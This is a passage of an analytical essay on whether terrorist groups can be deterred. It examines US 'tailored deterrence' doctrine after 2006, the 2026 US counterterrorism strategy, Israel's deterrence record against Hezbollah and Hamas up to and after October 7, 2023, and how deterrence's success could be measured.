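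In the 2006 review, the Pentagon contrasted tailored deterrence with a "one size fits all" approach and named three kinds of adversary: advanced military competitors, regional states with weapons of mass destruction, and terrorist networks. A large power such as Russia or China has much to lose, and its leaders have long experience dealing with Washington. The ruler of a smaller state may care far more than the United States does about a crisis on his border, and may fear that the Americans will overthrow him whatever he does. Terrorist leaders have few assets and are hard to find. American officials could therefore be most confident of deterring large powers and least confident of deterring terrorists.

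The review gave little detail on how to deter terrorists, and most of the nine decisions it listed under tailored deterrence were about other things. Two concerned ballistic missiles, three concerned aircraft and command posts, mainly for controlling nuclear forces, and four concerned computer networks and information sharing. The most clearly useful against terrorists was a plan to put conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles, so that a president could hit a distant camp within about an hour. Congress declined to fund it, partly because Russia or China might have mistaken a launch for a nuclear attack.

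RSIS (2006), a Singapore research school, found it hard to see how nuclear forces would deter terrorist groups. *Nuclear Weapons in U.S. National Security Policy*, a report for Congress, noted that neither Congress nor the public had discussed tailored deterrence much, so it was hard to tell whether or how it differed from Cold War deterrence.

### Three levers

U.S. Strategic Command gave a much fuller account. Its planners assumed that an adversary compares the benefits and costs of acting with what it expects to happen if it holds back. They gave commanders three ways to influence that comparison, and these correspond closely to the terms of the earlier formula, pB − qC < R. The examples in the table come from the command's list of effects that might deter a catastrophic terrorist attack.

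| Lever | Terms it changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deny benefits | p and B | Targets look secure; heavy casualties look unlikely; attackers doubt that anyone will call them martyrs |
| Impose costs | q and C | Leaders expect to be killed; the group expects to lose money and sanctuary; the attack dishonours its supporters |
| Encourage restraint | R | Defectors are safe; a political route stays open; authorities the group respects no longer approve of certain targets |

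Much of the scholars' work appears here, including delegitimization, which the planners spread across all three rows. They also recognized that a network has many decision-makers, and listed leaders, people who provide money or logistics, and foot soldiers as separate groups to influence.

The main historical example was Iraq in 1991, when the United States wanted to stop Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons against the coalition driving his army out of Kuwait. The coalition deployed missile defences, which lowered his chance of success. President George H. W. Bush warned him in a letter that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response", which many people read as a nuclear threat. The coalition also made clear that it wanted only to liberate Kuwait, which gave him more reason to show restraint. Saddam did not use the weapons, though nobody can say which of the three measures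 mattered most, or whether any did. Several senior officials later wrote that they would never have answered a chemical attack with nuclear weapons, which makes any future hint of this kind less believable.

The planners also considered the adversary's appetite for risk, which the formula leaves out. American strategists had learned in the Cold War to keep an enemy guessing about how they would respond. This works on cautious adversaries, who dislike uncertainty, but risk-takers may see it as an opportunity. The planners thought terrorist groups were often risk-takers and tended to discount threats of punishment, so they gave more weight to denial.

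They also saw how hard it is to threaten someone who is already under attack. Suppose a group's leaders expect a 90 percent chance of death or capture even if they attack nobody, and count that as a loss of 150. A threat to punish a new attack can raise the chance only to 100 percent, so it adds at most 15 to their expected loss. A banker who now runs a 5 percent risk of the same loss could face an increase of up to 142.5. By this arithmetic, threats of punishment should work far better on people at the edge of a network than on those the United States is already hunting.

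Offers have a similar limit. The planners conceded that American war aims might sometimes rule out any outcome the enemy could accept, and that deterrence might then play little or no role. They did not say whether al-Qaeda was such a case, but the White House had promised to destroy the group.

### Knowledge, capabilities and messages

To tailor deterrence, a government has to know whom it is trying to deter, and from what. Strategic Command wanted profiles of adversary decision-makers that described their values, culture and attitude to risk. Such profiles are difficult to write even for a well-known dictator, and harder for a network whose local cells choose their own targets, because analysts may not know who is making the decision. The planners saw one advantage: groups that recruit in public have to explain their goals, so their aims can be clearer than those of some governments.

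The government also needs suitable tools. The armed forces have missiles, guards and surveillance aircraft, but they don't control much of what is in the third row of the table. In an example about deterring an attack on an American base, the planners suggested letting a group take part in local politics or present its grievances without fear of reprisal, but noted that such benefits might be "well outside of the military's means". The nine decisions of the 2006 review suggest that a defence ministry that designs its own deterrence policy is likely to emphasize what it can buy.

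Messages may be the hardest part to tailor. The United States can reach other states through embassies and hotlines, but it had no regular way to talk to al-Qaeda and might have had to rely on third parties. A message meant for one audience also reaches all the others. If Washington promises to leave a local rebel group alone as long as it avoids al-Qaeda, the government fighting those rebels and American voters will also hear the promise. The more finely officials vary their threats and promises, the harder it is for any one adversary to work out which apply to it.

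### The "new deterrence calculus"

The campaign to apply deterrence to terrorists began inside the Pentagon. *Counterstrike* (2011), by the New York Times reporters Schmitt and Shanker, describes how officials had begun looking for a new approach by 2005, after years of trying to defeat al-Qaeda by brute force. Analysts in the military, the spy agencies and law enforcement then adapted ideas from Cold War deterrence. According to Schmitt's *Remarks on Counterstrike* (2012), the book grew out of a March 2008 newspaper article he and Shanker wrote about changes in American counterterrorism.

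Two of the book's central figures, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig and the Pentagon strategist Barry Pavel, argued in a briefing that economic, diplomatic, military, political and psychological efforts could together deter terrorist groups. In the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence for the post-9/11 era*, they note that the book credits them with a role in the first government-wide strategy for deterring terrorist networks. This history comes largely from people who favoured the policy, so it is better evidence of what they argued than of how much they changed policy.

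Deterrence did enter official policy. The Bush administration's *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism*, published in September 2006, called for a "new deterrence calculus" to keep terrorists and their supporters from attempting an attack with weapons of mass destruction, a narrower aim than deterring terrorism in general. The rest of the strategy left little room to offer terrorists anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism*, its core was to disrupt and disable terrorist networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2006) on the strategy quoted Bush's vow never to accept "anything less than complete victory".

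### What changed in practice?

One clear result was the Strategic Deterrence Assessment Lab, which Strategic Command set up to study how adversaries make decisions and to judge which American actions might influence them. Another was the warnings Washington issued in 2006 and 2008 to anyone who might supply terrorists with nuclear material. These warnings were new, and they were plainly deterrent threats.

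Most of the other measures that the doctrine described as deterrence predated it. The Treasury had been freezing financiers' assets since 2001, and airlines had already reinforced their cockpit doors. By 2003, American officials were also trying to separate the Moro Islamic Liberation Front from its foreign allies, and they had not needed a joint operating concept to do so.

The United States also continued to kill and capture terrorists, which did not depend on these measures. In its 2006 review, the Department of Defense described a need to "find, fix and finish" elusive enemies. The review's section on defeating terrorist networks lists 14 kinds of capability, including constant surveillance, special forces and rapid strikes, but does not mention deterrence. American drone strikes in Pakistan rose steeply over the following years and peaked in 2010. Even Strategic Command's planners acknowledged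 that against the most determined groups, denial might mean only "deterring the attack for long enough to find and destroy the enemy".

Supporters of the doctrine could reply that the same operation can serve both purposes. Strategic Command also recommended publicizing foiled plots, which a government might not otherwise do. But if deterrence had guided operations, officials should sometimes have passed up a raid to make a promise more believable, or chosen a target mainly for its effect on other people. Public evidence of such choices is scarce. The doctrine seems mostly to have grouped under one label the killing, capture and protection that were already under way, with the nuclear warnings as the main exception.

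Schmitt and Shanker were more favourable. They told Manea (2011) that the government's early focus on killing and capturing terrorists was "understandable, if clumsy", and they thought the later strategy was better. But Schmitt and Shanker (2012) warned that a determined plot would eventually get through, and that the United States could keep winning tactical successes "and still end in stalemate".

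### From terrorist networks to rival states

The counterterrorism strategies of 2011 and 2018 still focused on al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The 2018 strategy, from President Trump's first term, aimed to pursue terrorists at their source, cut off their money and supplies, protect American infrastructure and counter recruitment. Any of these might discourage an attack, but the strategy emphasised stopping terrorists from acting.

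By then, deterrence planners were turning back to large states. In 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin made "integrated deterrence" the centre of a defence strategy written mainly with China and Russia in mind. It meant coordinating the armed services, other parts of the government and allies. NSI (2023), a research company that works for the US military, quotes his aim of "reducing competitors' perceptions of the net benefits of aggression relative to restraint". This applies the 2006 comparison to a different kind of adversary.

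The debate over tailoring has moved the same way. Payne (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argued that tailoring can help make deterrence more reliable but has fundamental difficulties that people seldom discuss. Ford (2026), in the same series, proposed stepping back from "bespoke" deterrence towards "force posture supersufficiency", or forces with capability to spare, so that deterrence would depend less on exact knowledge of each opponent. This approach is easier to imagine with missiles and warships than against a terrorist network, whose members a government first has to find.

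President Trump signed a new counterterrorism strategy on May 6, 2026. According to IDSA's *The 2026 US Counterterrorism Strategy*, it was the first dedicated one since 2018, and it put drug cartels and "violent left-wing extremists" alongside Islamist groups. None of the section headings listed in SOF News' *U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy 2026* mentions deterrence. WaterISAC's *U.S. Government Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* summarizes the mission as identifying groups that intend and are able to attack Americans, then neutralizing them. Deterrence still plays some part, since the strategy provides for offensive cyber operations, including against state actors, and Defense One's *Cyberattacks are now part of US counterterrorism strategy* (2026) reports that the White House is trying to deter foreign hackers.

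Cartels are the strategy's first priority. Sebastian Gorka, the White House counterterrorism director, said the aim was to incapacitate their operations until they could no longer bring drugs and people into the country, according to Small Wars Journal's *2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (2026). This is brute force in Schelling's sense. It is a surprising choice because cartel leaders want to make money and survive, so they resemble the rational, self-interested opponent of classical deterrence theory far more than bin Laden did. But a leader has little to gain by giving up one drug or one route if he expects the United States to attack until his organization can no longer function.

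The threat may work differently on the people who carry the drugs. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, counted more than 40 deadly American strikes on vessels by May 2026 and called them unauthorized (*Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Trump Administration's Counterterrorism "Strategy"*, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). A sailor who hears about the strikes can avoid the danger by refusing the next trip, provided the Americans can tell smugglers from fishermen. But cartels can hire someone else or send the drugs by land.

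## What did Israel's long campaign against Hamas and Hezbollah show?

Israel was trying to deter armed groups on its borders long before the Pentagon made deterring terrorists part of its plans. Since the 1990s its main opponents have been Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that took over Gaza in 2007. Both should have been easier to deter than al-Qaeda because they had more to lose, since they controlled territory and depended on a local population. Hezbollah mostly kept the Lebanese border quiet for 17 years. Hamas fought four rounds with Israel between 2008 and 2021, and on October 7, 2023, it carried out the deadliest attack in Israel's history.

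### Cumulative deterrence and "mowing the grass"

Classical theorists counted any use of force as a failure of deterrence. Almog, a former head of the Israeli army's Southern Command, which covers Gaza, proposed a different standard in his 2004 article in the US Army War College journal *Parameters*. He thought a state in a long conflict should combine threats with actual force, answering each attack quickly, reliably and in proportion. No single blow would settle the conflict, but the victories would add up. Bahadur (2013), in *Israel's Concept of Cumulative Deterrence*, compares them to money banked for times of need. Over the years, the enemy is expected to reduce its attacks, then its aims, and finally prefer to negotiate.

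Kirchofer traces the idea, though not the name, to 1923, when the Zionist leader Ze'ev Jabotinsky argued that Arabs would accept a Jewish presence in Palestine only after losing all hope of breaching an "iron wall". Israel's wars with Arab states are the usual evidence that the idea can work. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Little Bit Pregnant* points out that these wars were in one sense failures of deterrence, but that Israel's victories also had a growing deterrent effect. Egypt fought Israel several times and then signed a peace treaty in 1979. But Egypt also got the Sinai peninsula back, and Israel never made Hamas a similar offer.

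"Mowing the grass" is an Israeli military phrase for repeatedly destroying a group's rockets, tunnels and weapons workshops and killing its commanders, so that it needs months or years to rebuild each time. Any quiet between attacks may come from the group's weakness, even if its intentions have not changed. In Schelling's terms this is mostly brute force, though officers may hope that it also deters for a while.

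An air strike looks the same under either policy, but the pattern of fighting over time should differ. If cumulative deterrence is working, rounds of fighting should become rarer or milder. If the army is only mowing the grass, they should continue indefinitely, at intervals that depend on how fast the group recovers.

Israeli officials often used the language of deterrence to describe their campaign against Hamas and Hezbollah. The scholar Dmitry Adamsky found that they had difficulty accepting that "defining continuous forceful pressure as deterrence is an oxymoron", according to a review on the scholarly forum H-Diplo. The reviewer adds that Israeli intelligence put much more effort into finding targets than learning what its enemies valued or feared.

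### Hezbollah and the 1996 understanding

Hezbollah emerged in the 1980s to fight the Israeli troops who had invaded Lebanon in 1982. Israel kept a "security zone" in southern Lebanon to keep attackers away from Israeli towns. In April 1996 it bombarded Lebanon for 16 days, hoping that the Lebanese and Syrian governments would restrain Hezbollah. Israeli shells killed more than 100 civilians sheltering in a UN compound at Qana. The operation ended with a written but unsigned understanding.

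Under its terms, armed groups in Lebanon would not fire into Israel, and Israel would not fire at civilians in Lebanon. Fighters were not to launch attacks from populated areas. Both sides kept the right of self-defence. A committee of American, French, Syrian, Lebanese and Israeli officials heard complaints.

Hezbollah continued to attack Israeli soldiers inside Lebanon after the understanding. If Israel responded by hitting Lebanese villages, it could expect rockets on its northern towns. Each side was therefore deterring the other. In his INSS article, Lieberman argues that these rules favoured Hezbollah, because many Lebanese would put up with hardship to end an occupation, while Israelis were less willing to suffer for a strip of foreign land.

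Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in May 2000. Attacks fell sharply, and those that continued were mostly in the Shebaa Farms, a small disputed area. On July 12, 2006, Hezbollah fighters crossed the border and captured two Israeli soldiers. Israel responded with a 34-day war that killed about 1,100 people in Lebanon, most of them civilians. Hezbollah fired some 4,000 rockets, and about 160 Israelis died. Many Israelis thought their country had lost. But Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said that August that he would "absolutely not" have ordered the capture if he had known it would lead to such a war.

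### Why was the Lebanese border quiet?

From 2006 until October 2023, Israel and Hezbollah had only brief exchanges of fire. Many Israelis credited their country's threats for this. In 2008 General Gadi Eisenkot warned that any village used to fire on Israel would suffer the fate of Dahiya, the Beirut district that Israel had flattened in 2006, and he promised disproportionate force. The laws of war prohibit attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, so critics objected to making the threat as well as to carrying it out.

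A second explanation is that Hezbollah's rockets also deterred Israel. Hezbollah had about 15,000 rockets in 2006, and by 2023 most estimates ranged from 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles. Israel bombed Hezbollah's weapons shipments in Syria many times but rarely struck the group in Lebanon. It would have had little reason to be so careful if only Hezbollah had been deterred.

Hezbollah also had reasons at home to avoid a war. It sat in Lebanese governments, needed allies from other communities, and had to answer to Shia families who had lost their homes in 2006. From about 2012 it was fighting in Syria's civil war, and in 2019 Lebanon's economy collapsed. Iran, its sponsor, also wanted to avoid a war. It was keeping Hezbollah's rockets in reserve to discourage an attack on Iranian nuclear sites, and would have gained little by using them up in a border dispute.

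All four explanations predict a quiet border, so the quiet doesn't help us choose between them. Later events are better evidence. On October 8, 2023, Hezbollah began firing at Israeli positions in support of Hamas. Israel's threats were no weaker than before, so they had not been enough to keep Hezbollah out. The threats may still have limited its attacks, since for 11 months Hezbollah kept most of its fire near the border and did not use its most powerful missiles.

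Israel escalated in September 2024. It blew up thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies that it had secretly supplied to Hezbollah, killed Nasrallah and invaded southern Lebanon. Hezbollah's rockets deterred none of this. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) describes a crippled organization that responded piecemeal, though some observers had predicted 3,000 rockets a day. By the ceasefire of November 27, the fighting had killed about 4,000 people in Lebanon.

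Hezbollah stayed out of the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, as the threat explanation would predict for a group that had just suffered heavy losses. But it joined the 2026 war once Iran's survival seemed to be at stake, although it was much weaker than in 2023 and had good reason to expect Israel to strike hard. Israel had also kept bombing Lebanon almost daily during the ceasefire, so Hezbollah had little reason to think restraint would keep it safe. By December 2026 the war had still not disarmed Hezbollah.

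Deterrence on both sides probably best explains the 17 quiet years between Israel and Hezbollah, when Lebanese politics and Iran's interests also favoured restraint. Israel's threats contributed, but the quiet also gave Hezbollah time to multiply its arsenal.

### Four rounds with Hamas

Israel withdrew its settlers and soldiers from Gaza in 2005. After Hamas took over in 2007, Israel and Egypt blockaded the territory. Four large rounds of fighting followed. The figures below are approximate and combine Israeli and UN counts.

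| Round | Days | Ground troops | Rockets and mortars fired at Israel | Palestinians killed | Israelis and others killed in Israel or in its forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | Yes | 800 | 1,400 | 13 |
| 2012 | 8 | No | 1,500 | 170 | 6 |
| 2014 | 50 | Yes | 4,500 | 2,250 | 73 |
| 2021 | 11 | No | 4,300 | 260 | 13 |

In each round, the Israeli government said it wanted to restore deterrence, and afterwards it usually said it had succeeded. Some scholars agreed. According to Kirchofer, Shmuel Bar, a former Israeli official, believed that Israel tolerated less violence after each round, so the rounds should become less violent over time. That did not happen. Hamas and its allies fired about 36 rockets and mortars a day in the first round and about 390 a day in the last, and the range of these weapons increased.

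The gaps between rounds do not show steady learning either. They lasted nearly four years, less than two, and nearly seven. The longest, after 2014, is the best evidence for cumulative deterrence, and many Israelis cited it. But it included violent protests at the border fence from 2018 and several short exchanges of fire. In one of these, militants fired hundreds of rockets over two days in May 2019.

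Hamas could also gain from a limited war. Lieberman writes that Hamas believed a short campaign could force Israel to grant its demands for wider fishing zones, open border crossings and money to pay officials. When violence wins concessions, it raises B, the value of success. Hamas could present its losses as sacrifices for the cause. Israeli reprisals therefore had to outweigh what Hamas gained by fighting. But Israel did not want to destroy Hamas, because it did not want to govern Gaza itself or leave it to someone worse.

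### Money, a barrier and missile defence

Israel also tried to give Hamas something to lose. From 2018 it let Qatar send money to Gaza, at first in cash. By 2023 it was allowing about 18,000 people from Gaza to work in Israel. Israel could stop the money and the work permits at any time, so in theory both raised R, the value of refraining. But the workers and their families gained most from the permits, and they had no say over an attack. Hamas's military leaders may have cared much less than the workers did about lost wages.

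Israel had other aims besides deterrence. Jones and Pinfold argue that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu tolerated Hamas in Gaza because a divided Palestinian leadership made a Palestinian state less likely. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, said that Israel wanted Hamas to be strong enough to rule Gaza but weak enough to be deterred. Netanyahu denies having had such a strategy.

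For deterrence by denial, Israel relied on a barrier and on Iron Dome, a system that shoots down short-range rockets. The barrier, finished in December 2021, had sensors and an underground wall to block tunnels. Defence minister Benny Gantz said it put an "iron wall" between Hamas and the residents of southern Israel. Iron Dome intercepted about 90 percent of the rockets it engaged in 2021 and saved many lives.

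Iron Dome had unintended effects. Lupovici notes in his INSS paper that an interceptor costs far more than the rocket it destroys. Hamas could disrupt life in Israel cheaply, and because few Israelis died, it faced limited consequences. Lieberman adds that Iron Dome made a threat to invade less believable. Suppose each round of fighting does Israel 10 units of harm with Iron Dome and 100 without it, and a ground war that would end the rounds does 200. If the government expects five more rounds, tolerating them means 50 units of harm with Iron Dome and 500 without it. With Iron Dome, the government therefore prefers to stay out of Gaza, and Hamas can predict that.

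### The belief that Hamas was deterred

Hamas seemed deterred between 2021 and 2023. It stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. Netanyahu attributed this to the blow Hamas had suffered in 2021. Lupovici writes that a few days before the October 2023 attack, Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, said that Israel had deterred Hamas for the next 15 years.

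Officials seem to have believed what they said about deterrence. Before the 2021 round of fighting, Aharon Haliva, who later headed military intelligence, said in a closed meeting that deterrence was much stronger than people thought. He had less reason to reassure the public there.

Some Israeli experts had warned against this reasoning. Yossi Baidatz and Adamsky, quoted by Lupovici, wrote in 2014 that officers took quiet as proof that force had worked, and that this connection "must be proven, and not assumed". A quiet group might be rebuilding, busy elsewhere, or waiting for a better moment, as in temporary deterrence. Captured documents suggest that by January 2023 Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas in Gaza, was discussing a "great plan" for an attack.

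### October 7, 2023

Early that morning, under cover of heavy rocket fire, Hamas fighters broke through the barrier in at least 60 places. They used drones to disable cameras and communications, overran army posts, and killed people in villages and at a music festival. Jones and Pinfold report that the attackers killed about 1,200 people, most of them civilians, and took 251 hostages to Gaza. The underground wall had worked against tunnels, so the attackers went over and through the fence instead, a clear case of displacement.

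Israel responded with air strikes and a ground invasion whose stated aim was to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force. By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinians killed. Its count does not separate fighters from civilians but includes many thousands of women and children. The war drove nearly all of Gaza's two million people from their homes and damaged or destroyed most of its buildings. A ceasefire began in October 2025, and Hamas released the last living hostages, but Israeli strikes continued to kill people.

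### What would each explanation have predicted?

Writers have proposed at least five explanations for the failure. The table compares what each one predicts with what happened.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel never proved it would fight a costly ground war | Restraint after ground offensives, renewed attacks after air campaigns | Long quiet in Lebanon after 2006 | Israel sent troops into Gaza in 2014; Hamas prepared for an invasion |
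| Israel was attached to its image as a country that deters | Officials treat quiet as success and violence as a reason to strike again | Official statements after each round | Does not explain Hamas's decision |
| Officials believed what they wanted to believe | They dismiss warnings that contradict the belief | They dismissed the attack plan | Does not explain Hamas's decision |
| Intelligence and border defences failed | A determined enemy finds and uses the gaps | Few troops, unheeded reports | Does not explain why Hamas wanted to attack |
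| No threat could hold while the political conflict continued | More violence as Palestinian prospects worsen, less as they improve | Cooperation by the Palestinian Authority in the late 1990s | Hamas bombed Israelis during the peace process |

#### Would a threat of invasion have stopped Hamas?

Lieberman thinks Israel fell into the attrition trap he describes. He argues that Israel's reluctance to risk soldiers in Gaza's cities and tunnels convinced Hamas that the next Israeli response would be like the last, and that a limited but decisive ground offensive in an earlier round of fighting would have changed that belief.

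Lieberman's best evidence comes from Egypt. Israel's raids in 1955 humiliated President Nasser without stopping attacks from Egyptian territory. After Israel conquered the Sinai in 1956 and then left, Egypt avoided war for 11 years, and Nasser admitted publicly that he could not fight. UN peacekeepers in the Sinai may also have helped keep the peace. Lieberman contrasts those years with the aftermath of the 1967 war, when Israel won a greater victory but stayed in the Sinai, and was fighting Egypt again within months. He therefore advises states to leave soon after winning.

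The later cases are less clear. Israel sent ground troops into Gaza for more than two weeks in 2014, mainly to destroy tunnels, and over 60 of its soldiers died in the campaign, but Lieberman writes that it used no ground troops. He also counts 2006 as a ground war, though Israel fought most of it from the air and launched its largest ground offensive only in the last days. If 2014 counts as a ground war and 2006 mainly as an air war, his pattern is much weaker. He could reply that the 2014 offensive was too limited. But if an offensive can fail either because it was too small or because the army stayed too long, the theory can explain almost any result.

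Whether Israel could have deterred the 2023 attack depends on what Hamas expected in response. Mousa Abu Marzouk, a senior Hamas official, said in 2025 that there would have been no attack if Hamas had foreseen the consequences. Lieberman takes this as a sign that a more credible threat could have worked. But Abu Marzouk lived abroad and said he had not known the specific plan. Lupovici cites captured documents and other evidence suggesting that Hamas in Gaza expected a massive invasion. It had stocked its tunnels with months of food and prepared ambushes.

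The two accounts are partly compatible. Sinwar may have expected an invasion but hoped that the hostages, foreign pressure and a wider war involving Hezbollah and Iran would stop Israel before it destroyed Hamas. If so, he would have learned little from a threat to invade. He may even have wanted a harsh response, as groups that use provocation do, because civilian deaths would turn opinion abroad against Israel.

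In May 2025, Lieberman also expected the war in Gaza to finally establish deterrence against Hamas, if Israel maintained it properly. It is too early to judge this for Hamas, but Hezbollah is a discouraging comparison. Israel invaded southern Lebanon in 2024 and killed most of Hezbollah's top leaders, but the group was fighting Israel again about 15 months after the ceasefire. Lieberman could say that Israel did not leave in time, because it had kept troops at five points inside Lebanon.

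#### Why was Israel unprepared?

Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan, which it called "Jericho Walls", about a year in advance, but analysts judged it an aspiration. In the summer of 2023, young women soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported Hamas fighters practising assaults on mock border posts and tanks. One of them wrote three reports. According to Jones and Pinfold, the senior intelligence officer of Southern Command dismissed such reports as alarmist. On the eve of the attack, Israel had 32 battalions in the West Bank and only two around Gaza.

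Jones and Pinfold add that Israel relied too heavily on electronic surveillance and may have had few informants in Gaza. Hamas knew that Israel was listening and probably said what it expected Israel to believe. But they think the deeper problem was that Israel's policy depended on Hamas being contained, and analysts adjusted their judgments to fit that assumption. Netanyahu's defenders reply that nobody gave him a specific warning about Gaza, and no evidence has emerged that political leaders saw the attack plan.

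*"Hamas is deterred" as wishful thinking* (2025), a study in the Journal of Strategic Studies, offers a psychological explanation in which senior officials accepted a comforting assessment that no longer matched reality and became complacent. This fits the dismissed warnings well, but it is easy to say in hindsight. To test it, researchers would need to know how often the same officials had dismissed alarming reports that turned out to be false.

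Lupovici argues that Israel had come to see itself as a country that deters its enemies, so its leaders needed to believe that deterrence worked. They interpreted quiet as success and violence as a sign that they needed another operation to restore deterrence. Many also said that deterrence was a matter of degree, which meant that no single attack could prove it had failed. When investigators asked Dan Halutz, the military chief in 2006, how the army was supposed to produce deterrence, he could not answer. The same habits persisted under several governments after 2006, which supports Lupovici's account over one that blames a few overconfident officials.

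These accounts explain Israel's surprise much better than Hamas's decision. They matter for deterrence because a visible, well-manned border might have convinced Hamas that the attack would fail. Hamas faced only two battalions and had a plan that exploited their weaknesses, so it had good reason to think p, its chance of breaking through, was high.

#### Could any threat have lasted?

Lupovici also considers what Hamas expected to happen if it held back. In 2023 Saudi Arabia was moving towards diplomatic relations with Israel without an agreement on a Palestinian state. Documents that Israel captured suggest that Sinwar feared the Palestinian cause would disappear from the agenda for generations. He also believed that Israel's right-wing government might change the arrangements at the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, a site holy to both Muslims and Jews. Both fears lowered R, so a threat that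 was strong enough to deter Hamas in 2021 might not have been enough two years later.

If the political explanation is right, better prospects should make restraint more likely, and the late 1990s offer some support for this. The Palestinian Authority, which then hoped to become the government of a state, jailed Hamas fighters, and by 1999 violence had fallen to its lowest level since the peace process began. According to Kirchofer, the Authority's leaders told a former Israeli security chief that they were doing this only because their people believed a state was coming, and that he could "forget about us" once their people stopped believing it. After talks collapsed in 2000, the Authority released Hamas prisoners.

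But this was how Hamas's rival behaved. Hamas had used suicide bombings in the 1990s partly to wreck the talks, so progress towards peace gave it a reason to attack. A settlement might have reduced its support and made a Palestinian government willing to police it, without changing the minds of its most committed leaders. The attack plan was also older than the Saudi talks of 2023, so those talks explain the timing of the attack better than they explain Hamas's ambition to carry it out.

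The explanations are more compatible than the debate over them suggests. Hamas had long wanted to strike Israel, had come to see waiting as more damaging, and found a border it could break through. Israel had the information to see this but interpreted it on the assumption that Hamas was deterred. The claim that a tougher threat alone would have prevented the attack has the weakest evidence.

### From deterrence to prevention

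Since October 2023, Israel has tried to keep armed groups from building up forces near its borders, whatever they seem to intend. It has struck Hezbollah's people and weapons during ceasefires, occupied a buffer zone in southern Syria, and attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. Under the 2025 ceasefire, Israeli troops withdrew to a "Yellow Line" that left them in control of about half of Gaza. That December, the military chief, Eyal Zamir, called the line a new border.

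Supporters of destroying an enemy's ability to fight say that this depends less than deterrence does on knowing the enemy's intentions. The Miryam Institute's *Israel Must Ditch the Policy of Deterrence* calls deterrence irrelevant to Islamist leaders and proposes permanently dismantling their capabilities. JNS's *The deterrence delusion* argues for a doctrine of "decisive victory" that eliminates the enemy's capacity to fight. If October 7 happened because officials misjudged Hamas's intentions, it makes sense to worry more about its capabilities.

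Deterrence remains part of Israeli thinking. The army's research centre published a study of it, Preisler Swery's *Israeli Deterrence* (November 2025). The Ynetnews opinion article *What victory looks like in the Middle East* credits the 2024 campaign in Lebanon with creating deterrence "for an extended period". Israel also still relies on deterrence against states. Modern Diplomacy's *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that the country's presumed nuclear weapons remain essential for deterring nuclear threats, even after the attacks on Iran.

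#### Strategic objections

Prevention has no natural end, because a group can always recruit more people and make more rockets. The army has to keep striking, much as it did under its earlier strategy of "mowing the grass," but more often and over a larger area. Prevention also requires good intelligence about what the enemy is building, and in 2023 Israel had Hamas's attack plan and still misjudged it.

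Buffer zones recreate the problem Israel had in Lebanon before 2000. Soldiers on foreign land are targets, and their presence gives armed groups a cause that local people may support. Lieberman warns against this kind of overextension. Constant prevention also weakens whatever deterrence remains, because a group can expect strikes even if it holds back.

Other critics think Israel is replacing one military answer with another. In *The Failure of Deterrence*, a report for the Israeli think tank Molad, Spiegel and Inbar (2026) distinguish the deterrence that helped persuade Arab states to accept Israel's existence from the "painful blows" that failed to prevent repeated wars. In a summary of the report, Spiegel (2026) links Israel's reliance on deterrence to its leaders' retreat from political agreements, arguing that a country that wants to preserve the status quo has more use for threats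 than for negotiations. Their argument requires only that a political alternative weaken Hamas among Palestinians, even if Hamas itself does not become peaceful. That weakening is plausible but would take years to test.

#### Legal and humanitarian objections

Israel's new approach faces the same legal objection as the American case for preventive war in 2002, that a possible future danger is not an imminent attack. Israel generally replies that it is already at war with these groups, or that it is enforcing ceasefires they have broken. This reply is stronger for a strike on a rocket crew than for holding territory indefinitely.

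Even in a lawful war, the law limits how an army may fight. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged crimes in Gaza that included using starvation as a method of warfare. It also issued one for Mohammed Deif, the Hamas military commander, whom Israel had already killed. Israel rejects the accusations against its leaders and the court's authority over them.

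The people of Gaza and southern Lebanon have suffered most of the harm from prevention, and most of them had no influence over the groups it was meant to weaken. In August 2025 a UN-backed panel of food experts confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City, though Israel disputed the finding. Under the ceasefire that followed, most of Gaza's people lived in the half of the territory that Israel did not hold, many of them in tents.

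## How would anyone know whether deterrence worked?

Israel had no suicide bombings in 2009, for the first time in a decade. Some senior officials credited deterrence, pointing to the force Israel had used in Lebanon in 2006 and in Gaza the previous winter. INSS's *Unusually Quiet* concluded that the evidence did not allow a firm answer, but that Israel's success was probably more modest than people assumed.

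Nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. Israel defends the demolition of attackers' homes as a deterrent, but as Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) report in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, Israeli officials admit that they cannot know how many attackers the policy has stopped. They can see that a group is quiet, but there are several possible reasons for that:

| Why a group may be quiet | What else we should then see |
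|---|---|
| It expects an attack to leave it worse off | It wants to attack and is able to, and its leaders cite the likely consequences in private |
| It is too weak | Attacks resume once it has rebuilt, even if the threats against it have not changed |
| It is preparing | Training, scouting and stockpiling continue or increase |
| It has switched to other attacks | Violence rises elsewhere or takes another form |
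| It has no interest in this kind of attack | The quiet began before the threat did |

### What leaders say and write

The best evidence is what leaders tell each other while they are still deciding. Captured letters and minutes can show whether they considered an attack and why they dropped it. Public statements are weaker evidence because leaders tailor them to an audience. For example, when Nasrallah said he had not foreseen the 2006 war, he was addressing a country that had just suffered heavy losses.

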